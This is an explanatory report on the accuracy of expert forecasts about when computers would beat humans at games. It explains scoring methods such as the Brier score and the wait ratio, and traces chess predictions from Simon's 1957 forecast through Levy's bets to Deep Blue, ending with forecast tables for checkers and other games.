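# How well experts predicted when machines would beat humans at games

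## How a prediction about a game is scored

People have been predicting when computers would beat the best human players for almost as long as computers have played games. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the talk in a review of the field's early forecasts, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Researchers, programmers and professional players have since made similar predictions about checkers, Othello, shogi, Go, bridge, poker and several video games, sometimes betting money on the result.

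Predictions about games are well suited to checking because a game has a winner and a match has a date. Most of the difficulty in scoring them comes from their wording. A forecast needs a *milestone*, a stated achievement whose date someone can predict and later check. It also needs a *resolution*, a decision about whether and when a program met the milestone as the forecaster worded it.

Three technical terms come up in nearly every game. In *game-tree search*, a program chooses its move by examining possible continuations and judging the positions they lead to. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the second match, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). In *self-play*, a program improves by playing against copies of itself, so it can learn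 with few human games or none. An *Elo rating* measures playing strength. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, that player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). That comes to 0.50 for equal players, 0.76 for a lead of 200 points and 0.91 for a lead of 400. The formula can also be used to estimate a rating from a score. In November 2025 a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by self-play, played 31 long games in which it started without one of its rooks. It scored 22 points, or 71%, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. A 71% score corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the engine a performance rating of 2321.

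### Five milestones in chess

"Computers will beat humans at chess" can mean at least five things, and programs reached four of them over roughly 25 years.

Machines reached the first milestone, beating a master, in the early 1980s. The first tier of the Fredkin Prize, a set of awards for progress in computer chess, was $5,000 for reaching this level. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it went to Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories for their machine Belle. A machine first won a game against the world champion at tournament speed in February 1996, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the opening game of a six-game match that it went on to lose 4–2. Deep Blue then won a match against him under tournament conditions in May 1997, by 3½–2½.

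Winning reliably is a further milestone, and people who knew the field well did not think Deep Blue had reached it. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that most experts had expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. After the match, they thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, and that the machine had yet to show it could beat the other top grandmasters. Results over the next few years partly supported this view: in 2002 and 2003, Kasparov and his successor Vladimir Kramnik drew three matches against commercial programs. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005, and Kramnik, then world champion, lost a match 4–2 a year later. The fifth milestone is solving the game, which means establishing the result of perfect play from the opening position,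 and nobody has done this for chess.

Suppose someone predicted in 1975 that computers would beat humans at chess within 20 years. How wrong this was depends on what counts as beating humans. The prediction was more than ten years too late for beating masters, one year too early for winning a single game against the champion, two years too early for winning a match, and about ten years too early for winning reliably.

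The time limit in a forecast can matter as much as the choice of opponent. In 1994 the program Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament, two years before any machine beat him at tournament speed. The handicap games that Leela now plays allow a rough measurement of the effect. When it gave a rook to grandmasters from the world's top 50 in blitz, usually with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, it performed at 2909. In the Jerusalem games, which had the same handicap but gave the humans 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, it performed about 600 points lower against weaker opposition. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players alive, lost blitz matches to it by 14–2 with an extra knight and 9½–4½ with an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an even larger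 handicap, in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight. In more than 400 games against masters and grandmasters at three minutes plus one second, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14. At classical speed, though, the project estimates that a grandmaster rated about 2600 would hold the engine level with just an extra knight.

### The outcome date

The outcome date for each forecast is the date when a program first beat a reigning champion, or an opponent of equivalent standing, on the forecaster's own terms. This is the date of the match or single game, depending on which the forecaster wrote about. If the forecaster named a lesser milestone, such as a master's rating, the outcome date is when a program reached it. In games with no official champion, a group of leading professionals has to serve as the equivalent.

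Accounts of even carefully designed milestones can differ on what was required. The middle tier of the Fredkin Prize, worth $10,000, went to the makers of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor. The Chessprogramming wiki says the award was for reaching international master status, while Time magazine reported that it was for a grandmaster rating, a higher standard. The top tier was worth $100,000. The Los Angeles Times, in *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*, described it as an award for the first time a computer beat a world champion. Read literally, that would include the single game Deep Blue won in February 1996. Campbell and colleagues, who built Deep Blue, wrote that the prize was for beating the champion "in a regulation match", which only the 1997 result satisfies.

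Many forecasts are much vaguer than this. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 prediction that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and asks whether a machine that could outplay humans at chess and do nothing else would count. He adds that a loose forecast is still usable if every reasonable reading of it gives the same result. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim, without making it stronger because one dislikes it or weaker because one likes it. They also judge predictions by their original wording, since people tend to misremember their failed predictions as correct.

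If all reasonable readings of a vague term give the same outcome date, the forecast is scored against that date. If they give different dates, the forecast is listed with each date and the error it implies. If no reading gives a date, the forecast is not scored. Scoring takes some judgment even when professionals wrote the questions. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when various tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in under a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that ten of 32 such tasks had become feasible by early 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to fifteen.

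### Calibration and the Brier score

When forecasters state probabilities, their forecasts can also be checked for *calibration*, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a set of events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. Rain fell 7% of the time when the forecast chance was below 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts separated wet periods from dry ones, but the high probabilities were much too high.

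The same paper introduced what forecasters now call the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose that in 2000 a programmer states, for each of four made-up games, the probability that a program will beat the human champion by 2010.

| Game | Stated probability | Outcome by 2010 | Squared gap |
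|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | program won (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | no win (0) | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| C | 0.4 | program won (1) | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| D | 0.2 | no win (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.90, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.225. Someone with no opinion who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly worse than the programmer. Rounding the programmer's forecasts to a flat yes for A and B and a flat no for C and D would have given squared gaps of 0, 1, 1 and 0, for a score of 0.5. Four forecasts are far too few to establish that the programmer was well calibrated, even though the probabilities add up to 2.2 expected wins, close to the two actual ones.

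Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. The squared gap has this property. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%.

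Scores from different sources can't always be compared directly. Brier added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and his scores must be halved to fit the modern scale of 0 to 1. The ten rain forecasts in his paper score 0.19, which is 0.095 on the modern scale, whereas the 0.19 that Levermore computed for the 2016 survey is already on the modern scale. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. It rained on three of Brier's ten occasions, so a forecaster who knew only that frequency and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. Anyone who says 5% for every game would get a low score on a list of games that no machine is close to winning.

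### Single dates and the wait ratio

Most predictions about games are *point forecasts*, which give a single year or number of years without a probability. A single point forecast can't be checked for calibration, because "in ten years" might express near-certainty or only a best guess. Muehlhauser gives the example of a forecaster who is right half the time, which is perfect calibration if they were 50% confident but poor if they were 90% confident. One could treat each named year as the date by which the forecaster thought the milestone had even odds of arriving, then check whether about half had arrived by then. But that requires many forecasts, and few forecasters have said they meant an even-odds date. In a rare early exception to naming a single date, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or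 about 13 to 30 years, though he gave no probability for that range.

The *wait ratio* measures the error in a point forecast by dividing the predicted wait by the actual wait. If someone in 1980 expects a milestone in ten years and it arrives in 2005, the ratio is 10/25, or 0.4. If someone in 1995 expects the same milestone in 30 years, the ratio is 30/10, or 3. A ratio below 1 means the forecaster expected the milestone too soon, and a ratio above 1 means too late. Unlike an error in years, the ratio puts five-year and fifty-year forecasts on the same scale.

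The ratio of predicted to actual waiting time can be very large for a small error if the forecast was made just before the event. A forecast of "five years" made six months before the win has a ratio of 10, although it is wrong by only four and a half years, so the error in years should be reported with the ratio. Averaging ratios can also suggest a bias that doesn't exist. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are errors of equal size in opposite directions, but their ordinary average is 1.25, which suggests that the predictions tended to be too late. The geometric mean avoids this problem because it gives 1.

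An *open forecast* is one whose milestone no program has yet met, and its error has only a lower bound. If someone predicted in 2010 that machines would beat humans at a game within ten years, and they still haven't by December 2026, the forecast is already more than six years too early. Its wait ratio is at most 10/16, or about 0.63, and shrinks with every year that the game remains unbeaten. If the predicted date is 2040, nobody can yet say whether the forecaster was too hopeful. Dropping open forecasts would make optimists look more accurate than they were, because only games that machines have won would remain. Even sets of forecasts written to be scored usually include some that are still open. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways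 from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counts 69 as resolved by June 2023.

Forecasts that machines would not win have to be scored separately. "Never" gives no finite wait, so a machine's win proves it wrong but doesn't produce a ratio. "Not within ten years", the form of a famous 1968 chess bet, can be marked right or wrong after ten years, but it doesn't show when the forecaster expected a machine to win.

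### Which predictions survive

The predictions people still quote are a poor sample of all the predictions made. Writers repeat bold forecasts, especially those that failed badly, so a collection of famous predictions overstates the typical error. Muehlhauser notes that people tend to support their view of long-range forecasting by listing a few prescient examples or a few disasters.

Retelling also distorts the predictions that people remember. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers the reporter had interviewed said that quotations in the article were invented. Muehlhauser describes this dispute, along with more cautious statements from the same period that hardly anyone repeats. A famous quotation therefore gets no score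 unless it has a source close to the original.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives further reasons why early dates are published more often. People who expect an event soon are more worried about it and write about it more. Someone writing a book about 2050 will mention a machine they expect by then, but may not mention one they expect in 2080. People who compile predictions also miss forecasts that something won't happen by a given date. An early version of a much-used dataset from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute included a bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It recorded a prediction for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who bet that one would, but none for Mitchell Kapor, who bet against him. AI Impacts very roughly estimates that public statements predict human-level AI less than a decade earlier than surveys do. A bias of that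 size would be serious for a single game, where the whole wait may be ten or twenty years.

Surveys suffer less from this selection bias because respondents usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and they have little reason to avoid a dull answer. Researchers can also check who declined, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did for their 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. But a survey of specialists cannot remove the tendency of optimists to enter a field, which AI Impacts considers a likely source of early dates in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. Bets have written terms and put both sides on record, including the side that says "not yet", but they leave out everyone who saw nothing worth betting on.

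## Chess: from the ten-year prediction of 1957 to Deep Blue

### Ten years from 1957

Herbert Simon made his chess prediction on 14 November 1957, in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion ...". They made three other predictions for the same period: a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of qualitative statements.

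Simon and Newell offered little evidence for their chess prediction. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints extracts in which they say that one computer plays a fair game of checkers and several others "know the rudiments of chess". Their confidence came mostly from their own program, which used rules of thumb to prove theorems in logic. They saw it as the start of a general theory of problem solving.

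The governing body of chess does not let computers compete for its titles, so no computer has ever been champion, and on a literal reading the condition excuses the prediction. The more reasonable reading is that a computer would be strong enough to win the title, and on that reading the prediction failed badly. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported that a program Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), the first program to play like an average tournament player was Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack, in about 1966. A computer beat the champion in a match 40 years after the talk, not ten, for a wait ratio of 0.25.

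Opinion at the time was divided. Dreyfus found a Soviet cyberneticist who called the ten-year estimate "conservative". A chess player quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembered laughing at it because "I knew too much about chess". The player dated the talk to 1956. Marsland and Schaeffer (1990), in *ComputerChess History*, date it to 1958 and omit the condition, saying that machines would "defeat all humans within 10 years".

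Simon conceded little about his predictions. When a philosopher asked him for the citation in 1998, he supplied it and added that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again "for the same reasons" (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He didn't explain why he considered them successful when the chess prediction was off by 30 years.

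### Levy's bet

The best-documented forecast of the next decade came from an argument at a party in August 1968, when David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, was attending a workshop on machine intelligence in Edinburgh. Levy beat John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, in a casual game, and McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy had recently beaten one of the existing programs easily and thought this was nonsense. In a 2005 interview, the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalled that he was earning £895 a year and offered to bet £500. Donald Michie, who ran the workshop, asked to take half of the bet.

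Accounts differ on whether the stake was £500 or £1,250. By Levy's account both figures are right, for different years:

| When | Who | Stake added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1968 | John McCarthy and Donald Michie | £250 each | £500 |
| about 1969 | Seymour Papert of MIT | £250 | £750 |
| 1971 or later | Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer | £250 | £1,000 |
| about 1974 | Michie again | £250 | £1,250 |

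*The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) converts the original £500 to $1,250, so the same number appears in both pounds and dollars, which has probably added to the confusion. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* also names Newell as Levy's opponent in the bet, though Newell had no part in it.

Levy's opponents were more confident than the bet required. Papert said he would bet on five years instead of ten, but Levy talked him out of it, saying it would be unfair. When Michie doubled his stake, he added a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped to develop. The parties put nothing in writing and shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978.

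The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as writing that "there seemed to be no point" in a formal challenge match until 1977, because no program was good enough. He then won short matches against a program from Northwestern University and against Mac Hack. The deciding six-game match took place in Toronto in 1978 against CHESS 4.7, the latest version of the Northwestern program. David Slate and Larry Atkin had written the program, which ran on a large mainframe in Minneapolis.

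The program examined continuations only to a limited depth, so it was good at short tactical tricks but missed anything further off. Levy planned his play around this. He checked each move for traps a few moves deep, then played quiet moves whose purpose would appear only much later. In the first game he overdid this and barely escaped with a draw. He won the next two. With 2½ points from three games, he tried sharp tactical chess to see what would happen, and the program beat him. He returned to the slow approach, won the fifth game, and took the match 3½–1½ without needing the sixth.

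A 70% score corresponds to a rating lead of about 147 points under the Elo formula. Levy thought the true gap was more than 200, since he had thrown away the fourth game as an experiment. Five games are too few to settle the question, but by either figure the program was not far below a strong master, which was true of no program in 1968.

McCarthy had said a program would be able to "beat" Levy, and one did beat him in a single game in Toronto, at about the ten-year mark. But all parties took the bet to be about a match, and Levy won on those terms. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid, so he should have received £1,000, but Kozdrowicki never did. McCarthy wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and the progress had come instead from programs that examined enormous numbers of positions in a fairly dumb way.

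### Levy's later forecasts

Later writers often quote Levy as saying in 1973 that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. No original source for the remark has been traced, so this report does not score it, but his bets are adequate evidence of what he thought.

Early in 1979, or a little later, Levy made a second bet, for $1,000, with Dan McCracken, a well-known author of programming textbooks. Levy bet that no program would beat him within five years. At the end of that period he played Cray Blitz, the reigning world computer champion, and won 4–0, though one of the games may have been a forfeit after a hardware failure. He had prepared with another international master, Danny Kopec, with whom he refined what he called the "do-nothing" strategy.

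He then stopped betting. He later said that by 1984 he could see serious progress coming, particularly from Ken Thompson's machine Belle. He offered a $1,000 prize to the first team to beat him in a match, and *Omni* magazine added $4,000. The offer had no deadline, so it didn't commit him to a forecast of when a machine would win.

Deep Thought, built by Feng-hsiung Hsu and fellow graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat Levy 4–0 in December 1989, the score Levy had predicted. Kopec had helped him prepare again, but the machine was now much stronger than Levy, and the strategy that had worked in 1978 failed. McCarthy's milestone had taken 21 years instead of ten, for a wait ratio of 0.48. Papert's prediction of five years would have had a ratio of 0.25.

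Levy's forecasts about the world champion are harder to establish. In *The Games Computers Play*, an early 2016 HuffPost column, he recalled an article in which he had named 1997 as the first year when a program would win a match against a reigning champion. The article is Levy (1986), *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, published in the journal of the International Computer Chess Association. If it did name 1997, the forecast was exactly right, eleven years ahead.

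An earlier account gives a different year. Levy and Monty Newborn described the 1986 forecast in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*, and a reader summarised the passage in a newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993). According to the summary, Levy plotted the performance ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the trend until it reached the world champion's level, in 1994. This account was written before the outcome was known, whereas Levy gave the 2016 account from memory, after a success. The available evidence doesn't settle which year he forecast, so this report uses both, with a wait ratio of 0.73 for 1994 and 1.0 for the year in the 2016 account.

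Levy did not stick to the forecast. In May 1989, at the world computer championship in Edmonton, organisers asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a program would be able to defeat the human champion, and Levy answered 2014. His chapter in Marsland and Schaeffer's book the following year suggests a possible reason. It proposed beating Kasparov through knowledge engineering, which means giving programs more of what human experts know, and the editors thought this would be difficult. If Levy believed that speed alone would not be enough, he had grounds for a late date. His 2016 column calls most of his predictions "spot on" and mentions the bets and 1997, but not 2014.

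### Why a straight line worked

Levy's graph made sense because chess programs of the period improved in an unusually regular way. Hsu and colleagues explain how. A player has about 38 legal moves in a typical position, so each extra half-move of look-ahead, called a *ply*, multiplies the number of positions by about 38. A technique called alpha-beta pruning greatly reduces this multiplier, in the best case to roughly its square root, or about six. Once the program has found one good move, it can reject an alternative as soon as it finds a single reply that makes the alternative worse, without examining the other replies. This pruning does not change the result of the search.

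A computer six times as fast can look about one ply further. In the 1970s programmers found that each additional ply added about 200 rating points. Marsland called Belle's playoff win over Chaos for the 1980 world computer championship perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than compensated for a lack of chess knowledge. Many artificial intelligence researchers had resisted that idea.

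The ratings that Hsu and colleagues give are enough for a rough version of Levy's calculation:

| Year | Program | Rating (US scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Mac Hack | about 1500, an average tournament player |
| 1979 | Northwestern's CHESS series | 2000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 |

The best programs gained 200 rating points from 1979 to 1983, or 50 a year. By the same article's figures, Kasparov's record rating was about 2900, which was 700 points above Belle's 2200 in 1983. At 50 points a year, a program would close that gap in 14 years, in 1997. Deep Thought's rating of 2552 in 1990 would have confirmed the trend, because it implies a gain of 50 points a year since Belle and again gives 1997 when extended.

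The exact hit was partly luck. If the line starts from Mac Hack in 1966, the slope is only 41 points a year and the predicted year is 2000. If the target is 2750 instead of 2900, the predicted year is 1994. Levy remembered the gap between the American and international rating scales as also being about 150 points, so a forecaster who confused the two could easily have moved the date by three years. It is unknown whether something like this explains his two dates. A forecaster in the mid-1980s who took the method seriously could reasonably have predicted a date between 1994 and 2000, which would have been an excellent forecast.

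The slope also has a plausible cause, which is faster hardware. Fifty points a year is one ply every four years, which requires computers to become six times as fast in that time. Their speed would have to double about every 19 months, close to the pace at which hardware was improving anyway. The line would hold as long as hardware kept improving and someone kept building chess machines with it.

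The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same reasoning. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that his earlier book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), had predicted a machine victory by the end of the 1990s. He had estimated that programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human players stayed level, so programs would overtake them in 1998, a year after Deep Blue's actual win.

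Hsu and colleagues extrapolated from speed instead of dates. They were designing a successor to Deep Thought that would examine a billion positions a second, more than 1,000 times as many. Searching one ply deeper takes about six times as many positions, so a thousandfold increase should add about 3.9 plies, or some 770 rating points. They rounded this to 800 and added it to Deep Thought's rating of about 2600 to get 3400. In October 1990 they wrote that the machine would prevail "perhaps as soon as 1992".

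The prediction was five years too early, for a wait ratio of 0.29. Much of the error was in the engineering schedule, as Deep Blue searched 126 million positions a second in 1997, about an eighth of the planned speed. But the rule for converting speed into playing strength was probably too generous as well. At 168 times Deep Thought's speed, the rule gives Deep Blue a rating of about 3170, and a player with that rating should score about five points out of six against one rated 2900. Deep Blue scored 3½. Six games are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the idea that an extra ply adds less strength when the search is already deep.

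People in the field doubted the trend while it was still holding. In November 1981, the Usenet post *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981) reported, citing Thompson, that brute force "may have recently hit a brick wall". Two years later, Thompson's machine passed a rating of 2200.

Robert Hyatt, who led the work on Cray Blitz, pushed back his forecast as the event approached. In the 1989 poll he had said 2000, but by March 1993 he thought that 2010 to 2020 "might be the decade". He had spent a couple of years on the problem of the isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawns to stop it and no friendly pawns to defend it. Such a pawn can win the game or be a fatal weakness. Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program could not, because the consequences lay beyond its search. He also doubted that Deep Blue would reach the planned 14 plies, and he thought Kasparov could survive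 the tactics of existing machines. Hyatt was right about the gaps in the machines' knowledge, but Deep Blue still had gaps of this kind when it beat Kasparov in 1997.

The Edmonton poll as a whole was more accurate than Hyatt's revision. The average answer was 2005, but that leaves out at least one respondent, David Cahlander, who said "never", so the median is the better summary. Jay Whitley, who posted the figures in 1993, judged the median to be about 2000, which was about three years too late. Hsu had answered 1994, and Larry Kaufman, a chess master who also worked on programs, had answered 1995.

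The question did not specify whether the machine had to win a single game or a match. Hyatt said he had understood it as a match. The newsgroup readers who answered it in 1993 noticed the ambiguity, and one of them, Don Wedding, predicted 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. The first date was correct, and the second was 23 years too late. Another reader expected a machine to win a game in 1996 but never a match, reasoning that no champion would agree to play once the machines were obviously getting stronger.

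### What the sceptics wrote

In 1965, two years before Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion, Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." He was describing the programs of the day, before Greenblatt had written Mac Hack. Dreyfus has a reputation for saying that computers could not play chess, which is a broader claim than the one he made.

Dreyfus's argument about the future had two parts. First, because the number of continuations grows exponentially, a program must use rules of thumb to discard most of them, and it will sometimes discard the winning one. Second, a program must judge the positions it reaches, and Dreyfus thought this judgment was circular. Whether a piece is in danger depends on factors such as what defends it, who is ahead and who has the initiative, and some of those factors depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A program would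 have to use crude definitions or loop forever. He thought people avoid the problem because they can leave their concepts vague until the situation requires precision.

Dreyfus admitted that for a finite game with exact rules the first objection was only practical, since in principle a machine could calculate everything. He put chess and Go in a class he called "complex formal", which digital computers could handle "to only a small extent". He gave no date, and he did not say that a machine could never win. If his text implies a forecast, it is that digital programs would remain far below strong human players, and that forecast had failed by the 1980s. He had a clue to why it would fail, since he remarked in a footnote that wherever anyone had compared them, programs without rules of thumb had done at least as well as programs with them. He assumed that the exponential growth in possible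 positions would keep such programs from playing chess well, but pruning and faster hardware let them search deeply enough to do so, even with fairly crude judgments of position.

Dreyfus's critics attributed to him a stronger claim than he had made. Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* attacks his explanation of why machines can "play checkers" but cannot "play chess". In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack and lost. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) goes through the game. The loss did not contradict what he had written two years earlier. It showed that the programs had improved and that Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, was not hard to beat. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he returned to Simon's prediction and correctly complained that no one in the field had checked it when its tenth anniversary passed.

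In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat every human player. Some programs might be able to, he wrote, but "they will not be exclusively chess players". They would be generally intelligent, with moods of their own, and might turn down a game to discuss poetry instead. He reasoned that play at that level requires the ability to step back from a system and see it whole, and that anything with this ability could not be confined to chess. He labelled the answer a speculation and said his opinions might change.

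This forecast was about the kind of machine that would win, so it has no wait ratio. Deep Blue, which did nothing except play chess, clearly falsified it. Hofstadter accepted this as soon as the machine won its first game against Kasparov, in February 1996. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter. "Now, I realize it doesn't." McCarthy was more optimistic when he took Levy's bet, but he too expected the winning program to be intelligent.

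The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a panel at the 1984 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. It does not name the panellists or give their individual views, so their predictions cannot be scored. The trend in the ratings was fairly clear by then, but the panel's disagreement shows that it had not persuaded everyone who studied the subject.

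### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Kasparov, world champion since 1985, made his first dated prediction at a press conference in Paris in January 1988. Asked whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he said "No way" and offered to advise any grandmaster who had difficulties. Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, at a tournament in California.

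In October 1989 Kasparov beat an experimental version of Deep Thought 2–0 in New York. He was more careful at Harvard the next month. According to a contemporary note reproduced in Chess for All Ages (2015), he said that machines were not yet a threat to the world champion, as his win had just shown, and that he would find a way to deal with them when they became strong enough to worry him.

Kasparov made his most specific claim in a private message that Hsu and colleagues quoted in 1990. He conceded that a machine that searched a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He expected the very best players to prepare for the particular weaknesses of machines. He had reasons for this, since Levy had beaten CHESS 4.7 and Cray Blitz in this way, and Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov's predecessor as champion, had beaten Deep Thought in February 1990. But Levy's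 defeat two months before Karpov's win had shown that preparation stops helping when the machine is strong enough. Later accounts of the 1989 match also attribute to Kasparov a more sweeping remark, that a computer able to beat the champion could also write the best plays, but this report does not score it because its source has not been traced.

Kasparov lost the opening game of his first match against Deep Blue, in Philadelphia in February 1996, but then won three games and drew two to take the match 4–2. In the rematch in New York in May 1997, he won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. Deep Blue won the sixth game and took the match 3½–2½, running at a fraction of the speed that Kasparov had said would not be enough.

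Chess forecasters erred in both directions. Success took two to four times as long as the founders of artificial intelligence expected. By 1989 the typical expert's forecast was somewhat too late, and the forecasts of several of the most experienced experts were far too late, while Deep Blue's designers were still too optimistic. In the table, waits are differences between calendar years, and a dash marks a forecast that something would not happen.

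| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Outcome | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer is world champion within 10 years | Match win in 1997; 30 years too soon | 0.25 |
| McCarthy and Michie | 1968 | Program beats Levy within 10 years | Match win in 1989; 11 years too soon | 0.48 |
| Levy | 1968 | No program beats him within 10 years | Right | – |
| Papert | about 1969 | Program beats Levy within 5 years | Match win in 1989; 15 years too soon | 0.25 |
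| Levy | 1979 | No program beats him within 5 years | Right | – |
| Hofstadter | 1979 | No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Wrong in 1997 | – |
| Levy | 1986 | Program beats champion in 1994 or 1997 (accounts differ) | 1997; 3 years too soon or exact | 0.73 or 1.0 |
| Kasparov | 1988 | No grandmaster loses to a computer before 2000 | Wrong within ten months | – |
| Edmonton poll, median | 1989 | Program can beat champion in about 2000 | 1997; 3 years too late | 1.4 |
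| Hsu, in the same poll | 1989 | 1994 | 1997; 3 years too soon | 0.63 |
| Levy, in the same poll | 1989 | 2014 | 1997; 17 years too late | 3.1 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Their next machine beats Kasparov, perhaps in 1992 | 1997; 5 years too soon | 0.29 |
| Kasparov | 1990 | A billion positions a second will not beat him | Wrong in 1997, at a lower speed | – |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | Ratings cross in 1998 | 1997; 1 year too late | 1.1 |
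| Hyatt | 1993 | Between 2010 and 2020 | 1997; 13 to 23 years too late | 4.3 to 6.8 |

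## Checkers, Othello and the forecast tables drawn up by game programmers

### Two tables, ten years apart

In *Which games will survive?*, Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg (1991) predicted how strong the best program for each of a list of games would be in 2000, whereas most of the chess forecasters picked a date for one event in one game. The three worked on computer games in the Netherlands and made their forecasts in 1990. In 2000 van den Herik made a second set, for 2010, with Jos Uiterwijk and Jack van Rijswijck, which they published in 2002 in the survey *Games Solved: Now and in the Future*.

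Both tables sort programs into five categories. A game is *solved* when someone has established the result of perfect play and a strategy that achieves it. An *over champion* program is significantly stronger than the human world champion, and a *world champion* program is about as strong as the champion. A *grandmaster* program beats most human players, and *amateur* covers everything weaker. Van den Herik explained in a later ICGA Journal editorial that the Dutch grandmaster Hein Donner coined "overchampion" in the 1970s for Viktor Korchnoi, who never won the world title but whose results Donner found extraordinary.

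These forecasts are for a level at a fixed date, so they do not yield a wait ratio. A forecast is a hit if the best program was at the predicted level at the end of the target year. It is too early if programs had not reached that level, and too late if they had already passed it. The table follows the lists in *Games solved*, in lecture slides by Tsan-sheng Hsu (2013), who is not the Hsu who designed Deep Blue. A dash marks a game missing from that year's list.

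| Game | Forecast for 2000 | Result | Forecast for 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-four | Solved | Already solved, 1988 | – | – |
| Qubic | Solved | Already solved, 1980 | – | – |
| Nine men's morris | Solved | Hit (1993) | – | – |
| Go-moku | Solved | Hit (1992) | – | – |
| Awari | Solved | Too early (2002) | Solved | Hit (2002) |
| Checkers | Over champion | Hit | Solved | Hit (2007) |
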